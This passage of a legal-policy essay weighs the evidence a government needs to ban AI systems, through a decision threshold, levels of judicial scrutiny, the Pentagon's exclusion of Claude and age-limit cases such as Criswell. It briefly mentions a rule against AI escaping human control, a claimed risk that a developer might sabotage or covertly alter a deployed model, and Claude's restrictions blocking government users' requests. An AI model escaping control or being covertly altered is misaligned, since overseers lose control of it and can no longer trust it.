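A decision-maker can make two mistakes: admitting an unsafe system or barring a safe one. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, H the net harm of admitting an unsafe one, and B the net benefit lost by barring a safe one. On average, admitting the system costs pH and barring it costs (1 − p)B. Admission is the better choice when

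pH < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B/(B + H).

If H equals B, the threshold is 50%, so the regulator should admit any system that is more likely to be safe than not. If H is 19 times B, the threshold falls to 5%, and the regulator should admit a system only if it is more than 95% likely to be safe.

Suppose a regulator will reconsider its decision on the heparin software in a year. In that time, the software would save one life if it is safe, or kill 19 people before anyone withdrew it if it is unsafe. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. Admitting it would then cause 1.9 deaths on average, while barring it would fail to prevent 0.9, so the regulator should bar the software even though it is very probably safe. If the regulator made many decisions like this one, nine in ten of the barred programs would have been safe, but barring them all would still have saved lives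 overall.

A 5% threshold for p allows a 5% chance that the software is worse than the regulator's safety limit. It is not an acceptable accident rate, so it does not let the software kill one patient in 20. The benzene opinion made the same distinction. A risk of one in a thousand might be significant, and OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

Working backwards through the formula also shows what a proposed limit assumes. Wasil and colleagues do not derive their limits this way, but a rule that rejects an AI system with a 1-in-100,000 chance of escaping human control assumes that escape would be about 100,000 times as bad as losing the system's benefits. That is plausible if escape could result in human extinction, but it would be a strange assumption about a dosing error.

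Arguments about who bears the burden of persuasion are often about the standard of proof. Requiring a developer to show that its system is 95% likely to be safe has the same effect as letting a regulator bar the system on a 5% chance of danger. At a standard of 50%, the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced or too thin for anyone to estimate the probability of danger, as it may be in most cases involving new systems.

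### Irreversible harm, disputed values and waiting

The threshold depends heavily on how long each mistake lasts. A regulator that reviews its ban every year loses only a year's benefit if the ban was wrong, but it cannot bring back anyone killed by a system it should have barred. This is the best reason for a strict standard, but it weakens if nobody reviews the ban. If the heparin software were safe, a 19-year ban would prevent it from saving 19 lives. B would then equal H, and the threshold would rise from 5% to 50%. A permanent ban like the one in Illinois therefore needs much stronger evidence of danger than a ban that expires after a year.

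Delaying a system can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die during a year's wait. Admitting one can be hard to reverse too. A hospital that has reassigned its dosing pharmacists cannot simply switch the software off, just as Italy could not block Replika without hurting its users. Averages are a poor guide to disasters from which a society could not recover, because no later successes would offset the loss. Sunstein's comparison with insurance supports some extra caution in such cases.

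People also disagree about H and B, partly over facts and partly over values, such as whether a death caused by a machine is worse than one that a machine failed to prevent. This disagreement affects the decision only when a system's chance of being unsafe falls between the two sides' thresholds. If one side thinks H is four times B and the other thinks it is 19 times B, their thresholds are 20% and 5%. Both would admit a system with a 2% chance of being unsafe and bar one with a 30% chance.

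In the benzene case, Justice Rehnquist wrote that Congress should decide whether to disregard possible future deaths because of the cost of preventing them, and that it had improperly left this decision to the Secretary of Labor. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust, although OSHA had not weighed costs against benefits. The government had argued that Congress had already done so when it wrote the law. An AI system's developer should not decide how to weigh harms against benefits, because it receives much of the benefit and bears little of the harm. M-25-21 has a similar weakness because it leaves the judgment to the agency that wants to use the AI.

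The formula allows only two choices, but a regulator can often run a trial first. Suppose a trial would show for certain whether the heparin software is safe. It would avoid the average loss from the better immediate choice, which is the smaller of pH and (1 − p)B. With p at 10% and H at 19 times B, the regulator would otherwise bar the software and lose an average of 0.9B. A trial is worthwhile if its expense, delay and harm to participants total less than that. If H equalled B, the regulator would otherwise admit the software and lose an average of only 0.1B, so the trial would be worth a ninth as much. For given values of H and B, a trial is worth most when p is close to the threshold. Real trials leave some doubt, so they are worth less than these figures.

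OSHA's benzene rule also banned skin contact with liquid benzene, although studies disagreed about whether the chemical passes through skin. An appeals court found that a simple test could settle this and held that OSHA had to get the answer before imposing the ban. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on other grounds and did not decide whether OSHA had to get the answer first. The appeals court's reasoning still fits the formula, since a regulator has little excuse for imposing a lasting ban without a simple test that would settle the question.

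Waiting helps only if someone collects evidence in the meantime. Justice Stevens suggested that OSHA could keep testing workers exposed to levels below its limit, which would show whether the limit was too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that making AI developers prove safety could encourage them to release models in phases. But calling a system a "pilot" can also be a way around the rules. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status and deleted the entries on its safeguards. To count as a trial, a pilot should have an end date and results that would stop it.

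### Shifting the burden in steps

The burden of proof can shift from one side to the other. A regulator could first ask whoever wants a system barred for some evidence of danger, such as an accident, a failed test or a specific account of how the system would go wrong. The threshold should be low because outsiders lack the developer's data, but it should not be enough to say that nobody has proved the system safe.

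The developer would then have to answer with the data it holds. If it refused, the regulator could assume that the data were unfavourable, which would remove the advantage of keeping them secret. Finally, the regulator would estimate p and compare it with the threshold. The burden of persuasion would matter only if the evidence were still too limited to estimate p.

For the heparin software, pharmacists might show that two similar programs overdosed severely obese patients because they raised the dose in proportion to weight. The regulator puts p at 30%. The vendor replies with good results from 10,000 old cases, but only 60 of those patients were severely obese. The regulator lowers p to 2% for everyone else and leaves it at 30% for severely obese patients. Its threshold is 5%, so it admits the program but requires a pharmacist to set the dose for severely obese patients. If the regulator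 had judged the program only as a whole, it would have had to either deny the software to patients it could help or expose severely obese patients to a danger that the vendor had not ruled out.

M-25-21 follows part of this sequence. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact takes the place of the initial evidence, and an agency can rebut the presumption. But the agency judges its own rebuttal, so a weak one can succeed. Requiring someone outside the agency to approve each exemption would fix much of this problem without changing the safeguards.

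Drug law requires every maker to prove safety, even if there is no initial evidence that its drug is dangerous, because legislators decided that drugs as a group are risky enough to justify this. The same approach makes sense for AI in roles where H is many times B and the first evidence of danger might be a death. Where mistakes do little harm and can be corrected quickly, whoever wants to bar a system should first have to present evidence that it is dangerous.

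## Levels of scrutiny for bans on AI

A government that bans an AI system may have to defend the ban in court. In the United States, the judge first chooses one of three main levels of constitutional scrutiny, which sets how strong the government's justification must be. If an agency rather than a legislature imposed the ban, the judge can also ask whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious".

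| Test | Purpose the ban must serve | How well the ban must fit it | Who must persuade the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Any legitimate purpose, even one that lawmakers never mentioned | A conceivable connection | The challenger, who must rule out every conceivable justification |
| Intermediate scrutiny | An important purpose that the government really had | A substantial connection | The government |
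| Strict scrutiny | A compelling purpose | Narrow tailoring, usually the least restrictive means | The government |
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | A purpose that Congress allowed the agency to pursue | A reasoned explanation that agrees with the evidence the agency had | The challenger |

Judges choose among the three levels of constitutional scrutiny based on which right a law restricts and how it classifies people, not on how dangerous the banned product is. Rational basis review covers ordinary business and safety regulation. Intermediate scrutiny covers sex discrimination and many rules that limit speech regardless of its content, such as noise limits. Strict scrutiny covers racial discrimination, restrictions on fundamental rights, and most laws that single out speech for its content.

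### One ban under four tests

Suppose a state bans the use of AI to answer emergency calls or choose which ambulance to send. The evidence is mixed. In a neighbouring state, such a system sent two ambulances to the wrong address, and one patient died. In a study of 5,000 recorded calls, the software chose the right response 96% of the time and human dispatchers 94%. Nobody has tested the software on callers who speak little English.

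The ban would easily survive rational basis review. It is enough that legislators might have worried about callers who speak little English, even if none of them mentioned it. The judge would not weigh the 96% against the 94%. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from replacing lenses without a prescription. The Court accepted that the law might be "needless, wasteful" in many cases, but left the legislature to weigh its advantages and disadvantages.

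Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that safety was its real purpose. If legislators had passed the ban to protect dispatchers' jobs, the state's lawyers could not substitute a safety argument at trial. The state would also have to show that the ban substantially improves safety, but the study suggests the ban would cause more errors than it prevents. The state could answer that the software's errors are rarer but worse, since a wrong address can lead to a death, while an unnecessary ambulance usually just wastes money. The case could go either way, and a breakdown of the errors by severity might settle it.

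The state would probably lose under strict scrutiny. Preventing deaths is a compelling purpose, but the ban covers every system and every caller. The state could instead require a person to take calls from anyone who struggles with English, have the software read the address back, or allow only systems that pass a test. It would have to prove that these measures would not work, and it has no evidence about any of them.

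Suppose an agency had issued the ban as a regulation. Federal courts review federal agencies' decisions to see whether they are arbitrary and capricious, and many states have a similar test for their own agencies. The agency could win by publishing the study and explaining why its concern about the untested callers outweighed the reassuring average. It could lose if it ignored the study or never considered human confirmation. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside a decision by NHTSA, the road-safety agency, to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. NHTSA doubted that the belts would save lives, because drivers could detach them, but it never considered requiring airbags alone.

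Arbitrary-and-capricious review is deferential, but it is stricter than rational basis review in one way. An agency must defend its ban with the reasons it gave when it acted, while a legislature's lawyers can offer new reasons at trial. An agency that loses can often impose the same ban again with a better explanation.

A court would almost certainly apply rational basis review to the dispatcher statute, because the statute regulates a service and restricts no fundamental right. The same would be true of most bans on AI in driving, flying or dosing drugs. The US Constitution therefore requires almost no evidence for these bans, and any stricter standard has to come from a statute or the legislature's own judgment.

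### Whose rights a ban restricts

AI systems hold no constitutional rights, so a challenge to the ban has to rest on the rights of a person or company. The developer loses sales, and an ambulance company loses a tool it wanted to use. Courts treat both as economic losses and apply rational basis review.

Patients do not necessarily have a stronger claim, even though they may lose much more. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that terminally ill patients have no fundamental right to unapproved experimental drugs. A patient who wanted an unapproved AI system to set their heparin dose would face the same obstacle.

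A free-speech claim is the most promising route to stricter review. A developer can argue that its system's output is the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered an early argument of this kind in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' rights.

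This speech-based argument suits AI therapists far better than AI pilots, because controlling an aircraft involves little speech. An AI dispatcher falls between the two, since it might talk a caller through chest compressions as well as choose an ambulance. Banning AI from giving those instructions might need much more justification than banning it from choosing ambulances, although bad advice about a cardiac arrest can be as deadly as sending an ambulance to the wrong address.

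### Abbott's principle of legal neutrality

Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should not discriminate between people and AI when they do the same task. Abbott thinks that unequal rules lead people to choose the worse performer, and that people are worse off as a result. The argument does not depend on machines having rights.

One of Abbott's examples is payroll tax. A US employer pays it on a worker but not on a machine, so the employer may automate a job even when the worker would be cheaper before tax. Another example is liability for accidents. Courts usually ask whether a human driver was careless, while a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. Abbott would apply the carelessness standard to an AI system too, once its maker proves that it is safer than a person, so that the law does not discourage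 the safer option.

Neutrality would require the state to replace the dispatcher ban with one rule for all ambulance dispatchers, human or software. For instance, the state could require the right response in 95% of test calls. The software in the study above would meet that standard, but the human dispatchers would not.

Giving people and AI systems the same test can still obscure differences in risk. Every copy of a program shares its flaws, so a dispatch centre using AI and one staffed by people could have the same average accuracy but very different chances of making many errors in one night. A test designed for people may also be too easy for software, because it may leave out abilities that examiners can take for granted only in people.

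Neutral wording can also hide unequal treatment, as when a rule requiring two pilots shuts out an AI copilot. A legislature may also want to treat people differently from AI for reasons unrelated to performance, such as keeping jobs in a small town or keeping a human in charge of life-and-death decisions. Abbott's principle does not refute those reasons, but it makes them harder to present as safety measures.

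The principle is more convincing if it requires states to justify different rules than if it requires identical rules. A state that tests how software handles callers who speak little English, but never tests its human staff, should be able to name a difference that justifies this, such as that staff can call an interpreter and the software cannot. If it cannot name one, it should test both. This requirement is modest but still stricter than rational basis review.

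### Montana's right to compute

A legislature can choose a stricter test than the Constitution requires, as Montana did in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, and the word "demonstrably" suggests that a plausible worry is not enough.

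If Montana's health department banned AI dispatchers, a private ambulance company could use the Act to demand evidence that a court applying rational basis review would not require. The department would need to show why human confirmation or individual approval would not be enough. The Act protects private use, so a county's own emergency centre probably could not rely on it.

The Act has two other weak points. The state could argue that dispatching by AI stops being a "lawful purpose" once a rule prohibits it. A court should reject that reading, since it would exempt any ban from the Act, but the wording doesn't rule it out. The Act is also an ordinary statute, so it constrains agencies and local governments more reliably than it constrains the legislature, which can later make exceptions or repeal it.

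The Act separately requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy. An operator may therefore have to document its precautions even where the state could not justify a ban.

### *Chiles v. Salazar* and AI therapy

Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from using talk therapy to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor seeking to transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, sued. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles, according to *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. The Court held that both lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny, because Colorado allowed one viewpoint and prohibited the other.

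Justice Gorsuch, who wrote for the majority, rejected the idea that speech loses its protection when a state calls it therapy. He also warned against "reflexive deference" to prevailing professional views, noting that psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as an illness. A state that had to defend a ban on AI therapy under strict scrutiny would therefore need more than statements from professional associations. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that states have long had the power to regulate medical practice.

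Unlike Colorado's law, a ban on all AI therapy, such as Illinois's, applies regardless of viewpoint. It bars a chatbot from either encouraging or discouraging a client's transition. In a concurrence joined by Justice Sotomayor, Justice Kagan wrote that *Chiles* would have been a closer case if Colorado's law had been "content-based but viewpoint-neutral". An AI therapy ban could fit that description. It is arguably content-based, since the same chatbot may still discuss other subjects, such as cooking.

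Such a ban could still be struck down despite the concurrence. The majority treated restrictions on content as generally subject to strict scrutiny, and Kagan and Sotomayor are only two justices. Even with Jackson, who would have upheld Colorado's law, they are two votes short of a majority. It is also unsettled whose speech an AI therapist produces. Chiles was a person speaking to her own clients, whereas a developer may not know what its chatbot is telling users.

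The evidence a state needs depends heavily on how courts answer these questions, even though the answers don't change the danger to clients. If a chatbot's output is not speech, the state may need no evidence at all. If strict scrutiny applies, the state must show that AI therapy does serious harm and that narrower measures would not prevent it. Those measures might include approving individual products or requiring a chatbot to transfer clients in crisis to a person.

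### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed a ban on Anthropic's Claude and reached opposite conclusions. The ban came after Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It excluded one company's products rather than a class of AI, and the government said it feared sabotage rather than error. But the courts had to examine what evidence a government needs to exclude an AI system, and the record is unusually detailed.

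Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the Northern District of California, sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Department had always prohibited both uses. The Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

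The government then acted in three steps:

- On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out.
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252, a procurement law, which excluded it from supplying national security systems.

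The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Department's rules instead required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but he did not explain how it could do so.

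Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not dispute. A Claude model does not change once the Department has installed it, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government then dropped its claim about mid-operation interference and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version.

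The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. This badly damaged its case, because if opacity is too dangerous for national security systems, that is a reason to exclude every opaque model, including those of Anthropic's competitors, and not only Claude. The government's remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

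#### Alternatives, notice and reasons

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Secretary must also tell Congress which measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth stated the conclusion, but Judge Lin found no discussion of alternatives in the record. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. The Department could have removed Claude through its ordinary procurement powers, and it already controlled when any new version was deployed.

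This requirement resembles the least-restrictive-means part of strict scrutiny, but it comes from a statute about buying computer systems. Congress could put the same requirement in a law on medical or transport AI. A regulator would then have to examine alternatives before imposing a ban, even though the Constitution would not require that step.

Judge Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Unless there is real urgency, the government must give a company notice and a chance to reply before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for contracts. Anthropic saw the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. Lin thought earlier notice would have mattered because the memorandum reflected a misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. A short exchange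 of letters can reveal such an error with little effort, and it would be just as useful to a regulator considering a ban on dispatch software.

The designation was also arbitrary and capricious. Michael wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext.

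The burden of proof worked differently for Anthropic's claim that the ban was retaliation for its public criticism. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the ban. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same ban anyway, and Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his own authority.

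The ruling left agencies free to stop using Claude and to end their contracts by lawful means. Nobody disputed that the Department could choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. A buyer can therefore stop using an AI system on fairly thin evidence, but it needs a much better case to exclude the developer from all government work or to stop other companies from dealing with the developer.

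Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. The objection is reasonable for the Department's own purchases, because a commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a tool will refuse. But it does not justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial work, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's announcement.

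#### The second case

Hegseth had also excluded Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. In September 2026, that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, roughly to operate or control skilfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns hostile acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees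 with her.

The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. On due process, the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion.

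On the speech question, the majority relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Department acted only when contract talks failed. Lin had the same timeline but gave more weight to Hegseth's and Trump's attacks on the company's rhetoric, and to the fact that the Department had accepted the contractual restrictions for two years.

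The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect safety-critical uses beyond defence, because the 2018 law applies to federal agencies generally. If a developer's open refusal to permit a use counts as a supply chain risk, developers have a reason to leave such limits out of their contracts. Those limits can be useful evidence about a system's reliability. Amodei's refusal on autonomous weapons showed the Department that Claude's developers did not think it reliable enough for that use.

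Neither case is necessarily over. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed against an earlier injunction from March, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

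### Judging the ban and judging the system

A court can strike down a ban without finding the banned system safe. Judge Lin ruled on the government's reasons and procedures, and neither court decided whether Claude was fit for any particular military job. Likewise, a court could strike down the dispatcher ban even if the software were too unreliable to dispatch ambulances.

Higher stakes increase the evidence a developer should have to produce, but they meet only part of the state's burden in defending a ban. The state has a weak reason to ban software that only books routine trips to a clinic, and little reason to demand much proof from its developer. If the software handles cardiac arrests, the state has a compelling reason to act, and the developer should have to produce far more evidence. But strict scrutiny also requires the state to show that a ban is narrowly tailored, and high stakes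 are not evidence of that.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the dispatch software is unsafe. Because errors can kill, it will approve a system only if that chance is below 5%, so it should reject this one for now. But a court applying strict scrutiny should strike down a permanent ban on every such system, because the state could hardly call the ban necessary when this system is probably safe. The two results are consistent because the ban covers every present and future system, while the regulator's refusal covers one product and rests on today's evidence.

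A legislature can make developers prove safety without imposing a ban by requiring approval for each system. This is less restrictive than a ban because a good enough system can be approved. But if approval is impossible to obtain, because the state never writes a test or demands a trial that the law prohibits anyone from running, the requirement works as a ban and a court should review it as one. Requiring permission in advance also raises separate constitutional problems where speech is involved.

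High stakes can also make judges more reluctant to question the government, so it may have to prove the least in cases where an error would be most serious. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it contrasted the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a conflict. In its final ruling, the majority wrote that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

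Judges can check whether officials wrote down their reasons before acting, considered any alternatives and let the developer correct mistakes about its product. These checks don't require expertise in how a military should use AI, which judges lack.

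## When a whole class can be excluded

A state can defend most bans on AI in court with almost no evidence, but an American employer needs much more to bar older workers from a job on safety grounds. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 allows an age limit only if it is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the particular business". In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what an employer must prove. The case does not bind anyone who bars AI, but its reasoning suits any rule that excludes a whole class because some of its members are dangerous.

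### The *Criswell* test

Western's larger airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who watched an instrument panel and took the flight controls only if both pilots could not fly. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule made airline pilots stop at 60, but the FAA had refused to set an age limit for flight engineers. Western retired its engineers at 60 anyway. Two of its captains, Criswell and Starley, asked to become flight engineers when they turned 60 in 1978, and Western refused. They and an engineer whom Western had retired sued and won before a jury. Western argued that its limit protected passengers, but the official who retired the three men admitted that he had no personal knowledge of any safety reason for it.

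The Supreme Court upheld the verdict without dissent. It adopted a test from an earlier case about a bus company that refused to hire drivers over 40. The employer must prove two things:

1. The qualification behind the age limit, such as a low risk of sudden collapse, is reasonably necessary to safety.
2. The employer has to use age as a proxy for that qualification, either because all or substantially all people over the limit would be unable to do the job safely, or because assessing them individually is impossible or highly impractical.

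A proxy is an easily observed trait that a decision-maker uses in place of the ability that matters. Higher stakes justify a stricter qualification, so an airline may insist on very healthy engineers. But higher stakes do not mean that the airline has to use age as a proxy for health. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made a similar point in *Tuohy v. Ford Motor Company* (1982), which concerned a pilot of Ford's company planes. The court accepted that the danger to passengers might lower the level of proof Ford needed, but Ford still had to prove that its age limit was necessary.

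Western asked for a weaker standard, under which it would win if it had a "rational basis in fact" for believing that it could not identify the unfit engineers individually. It argued that medical disputes never end in certainty, so an employer should be free to take the cautious side when qualified experts disagree.

The Court replied that this standard would amount to telling the jury to find for the employer. An employer could call retirement at almost any age rational and could always hire an expert to agree. But under the proper standard, Western only had to show that individual testing was more likely than not to be highly impractical, and the Court thought it reasonable to "err on the side of caution in a close case".

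Western's case clearly failed. Several large airlines employed flight engineers over 60 without any decline in safety. The FAA had individually assessed pilots grounded by alcoholism or heart disease and let some of them fly again. Pilots who failed the strictest medical examination could become flight engineers if they passed a less strict one.

Comparisons like these would also show when the case for barring AI is weak. A hospital that barred all dosing software would have to explain why it tests every other medical device individually, and why bleeding is no more common at hospitals that use the software.

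### Generalisations that are accurate enough

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer was more sympathetic to rules like Western's. His *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends generalisations that have a sound statistical basis even though they misjudge some individuals. One of his examples was the retirement age for pilots.

Schauer pointed out that individual assessment also relies on generalisations. A doctor who grounds a pilot for a blocked artery is predicting that pilot's future from what happened to other people with blocked arteries. The choice is therefore between a coarse generalisation and a finer one, which usually costs more and gives examiners more room for error and favouritism. A speed limit slows down excellent drivers too, but few people would prefer to let the police judge each driver's skill.

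The main objection is that a coarse generalisation may be accurate but still worse than an affordable alternative. Older pilots do have more heart attacks, but if a scan predicts them better than age does, a healthy pilot has good reason to complain about being judged by age. Schauer's argument is strongest where no good test exists or where testing costs more than it is worth. Under *Criswell*, an employer may exclude a class in much the same circumstances, but must prove that those circumstances exist.

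A generalisation can also become outdated without anyone noticing, because the people it excludes never get the chance to disprove it.

### Airline pilots over 60

The FAA adopted its age limit for airline pilots in 1959, reasoning that heart attacks and strokes become more common towards 60 and that doctors could not predict who would have one. The limit never had to pass the *Criswell* test, because the age discrimination law binds employers and not a safety regulator, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Professional Pilots Federation v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1997).

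*Aviation Safety* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, states that 418 pilots had asked for exemptions by 1989 and the FAA had granted none. Yet between 1960 and 1988 the FAA issued 1,301 medical certificates to pilots with conditions that would normally disqualify them. The agency explained that doctors can monitor a known heart condition, whereas an apparently healthy 61-year-old might develop any of a large number of conditions.

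The rule made its own premise very hard to test, because no American over 60 was flying large airliners. In *Baker v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1990), the Seventh Circuit found serious flaws in both sides' accident statistics. The pilots had counted accidents per pilot, which makes pilots who rarely fly look safer than they are. The FAA had counted only accidents outside the airlines, but for younger pilots it divided them by all hours flown, including hours in airliners. If a younger and an older group each had one accident in 100,000 hours of private flying, and the younger group also flew 300,000 hours in airliners, the FAA's method would make the younger group look four times as safe.

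Later studies had similar trouble. In 1993 the contractor Hilton Systems found that airline pilots' accident rates fell slightly as they approached 60, but it had no data on airline pilots over 60. A later study for the FAA added pilots aged 60 to 63 and found a U-shaped curve, with accident rates rising again among the oldest. The age limit kept the added pilots out of large airliners, so they must have been doing other kinds of flying.

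A trial could have filled the gap. In 1981 a panel of the National Institutes of Health found that the age of 60 had no special medical significance. It recommended keeping the rule but letting a selected group of older pilots fly as part of a study, according to the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *Aman v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The FAA proposed such a trial in 1982 but dropped it two years later because it had no test for choosing pilots who could take part safely.

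The judges in *Baker* admitted that the pilots faced a "Catch-22". The pilots could not get exemptions until they showed that they could fly airliners safely, which they could not show without exemptions. They lost because they had the burden of proof. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit also ruled for the FAA, saying that a regulator need not "periodically put his hand into the fire" to measure the danger. Judge Wald, dissenting, called the FAA's acceptance of the Catch-22 "the epitome of arbitrary action".

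Pilots then offered a cognitive test that the FAA had developed and used on pilots seeking medical exemptions. The FAA replied that there was too little data on the test's reliability and no established score at which a pilot became unfit, according to Quimbee's *Yetman v. Garvey*.

The majority in 1997 was right that a regulator should not endanger passengers just to collect data. But an airliner has two pilots. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) reports that five airline pilots, all aged 48 to 57, died at the controls between 1994 and December 2007, and that none of the deaths caused an accident. A trial that paired each older pilot with a younger one would have greatly reduced the danger from a heart attack. The pairing would have helped less against a slow decline in judgment, which the FAA also feared and which a co-pilot might miss.

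The limit rose without an American trial. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, raised its limit to 65 for pilots who flew with someone under 60. Congress raised the American limit to 65 in December 2007. By then, according to the D.C. Circuit (2013), institutional support for the old limit had "dwindled".

Data on the change came only after it was made. GAO found that health problems in pilots aged 60 or over had caused no accidents in the first 22 months, but warned that this period was too short to show whether the change was safe. In June 2009, a 60-year-old captain died on a flight from Brussels to Newark, three months after passing a medical examination, and the first officer landed normally. The captain's death supports the FAA's claim that examinations miss heart disease, but the safe landing also shows that a second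 pilot can prevent a disaster.

The dispute is now over the age limit of 65. In October 2025 ICAO rejected a proposal from the airlines to raise it to 67. The American pilots' union, ALPA, said in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025) that current data did not support an increase, and it welcomed ICAO's promise of better data. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Urges President Trump to Advocate for Raising the Pilot Retirement*, Senator Ted Cruz, who supports 67, cites GAO's finding of no health-related accidents. That finding is weak support for a higher limit because it covers 22 months in which no American airline pilot could fly past 65.

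One age limit can also be used to justify another. American Airlines once preferred not to hire pilots over 30, because a new pilot needed 10 to 15 years to become a captain and had to stop at 60. The Fifth Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. American Airlines, Inc* (1995) recounts that a court accepted this as a way of getting experienced captains. Anyone reviewing a bar on AI should therefore check whether it rests on evidence or on another bar.

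### Truck drivers who use insulin

In 1970 the US government barred people who take insulin for diabetes from driving trucks and buses between states. Insulin use was a proxy for the risk of severe hypoglycaemia, low blood sugar that can make a driver confused or unconscious. The federal truck-safety agency's *Qualifications of Drivers; Diabetes Standard* (FMCSA, 2018) describes how the ban ended.

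The government began granting waivers in 1993, but a court invalidated the programme a year later. In 1998 Congress told the Transportation Department to find out whether screening and monitoring could be at least as safe as the ban. With help from medical experts, the department concluded that screening and monitoring could be, and it began granting individual exemptions in 2003. Applicants at first needed three years' experience driving commercial vehicles while on insulin, which the ban stopped them from getting on interstate routes. Congress removed that requirement in 2005, according to FMCSA's *Qualification of Drivers; Exemption Applications; Diabetes Mellitus* (2018).

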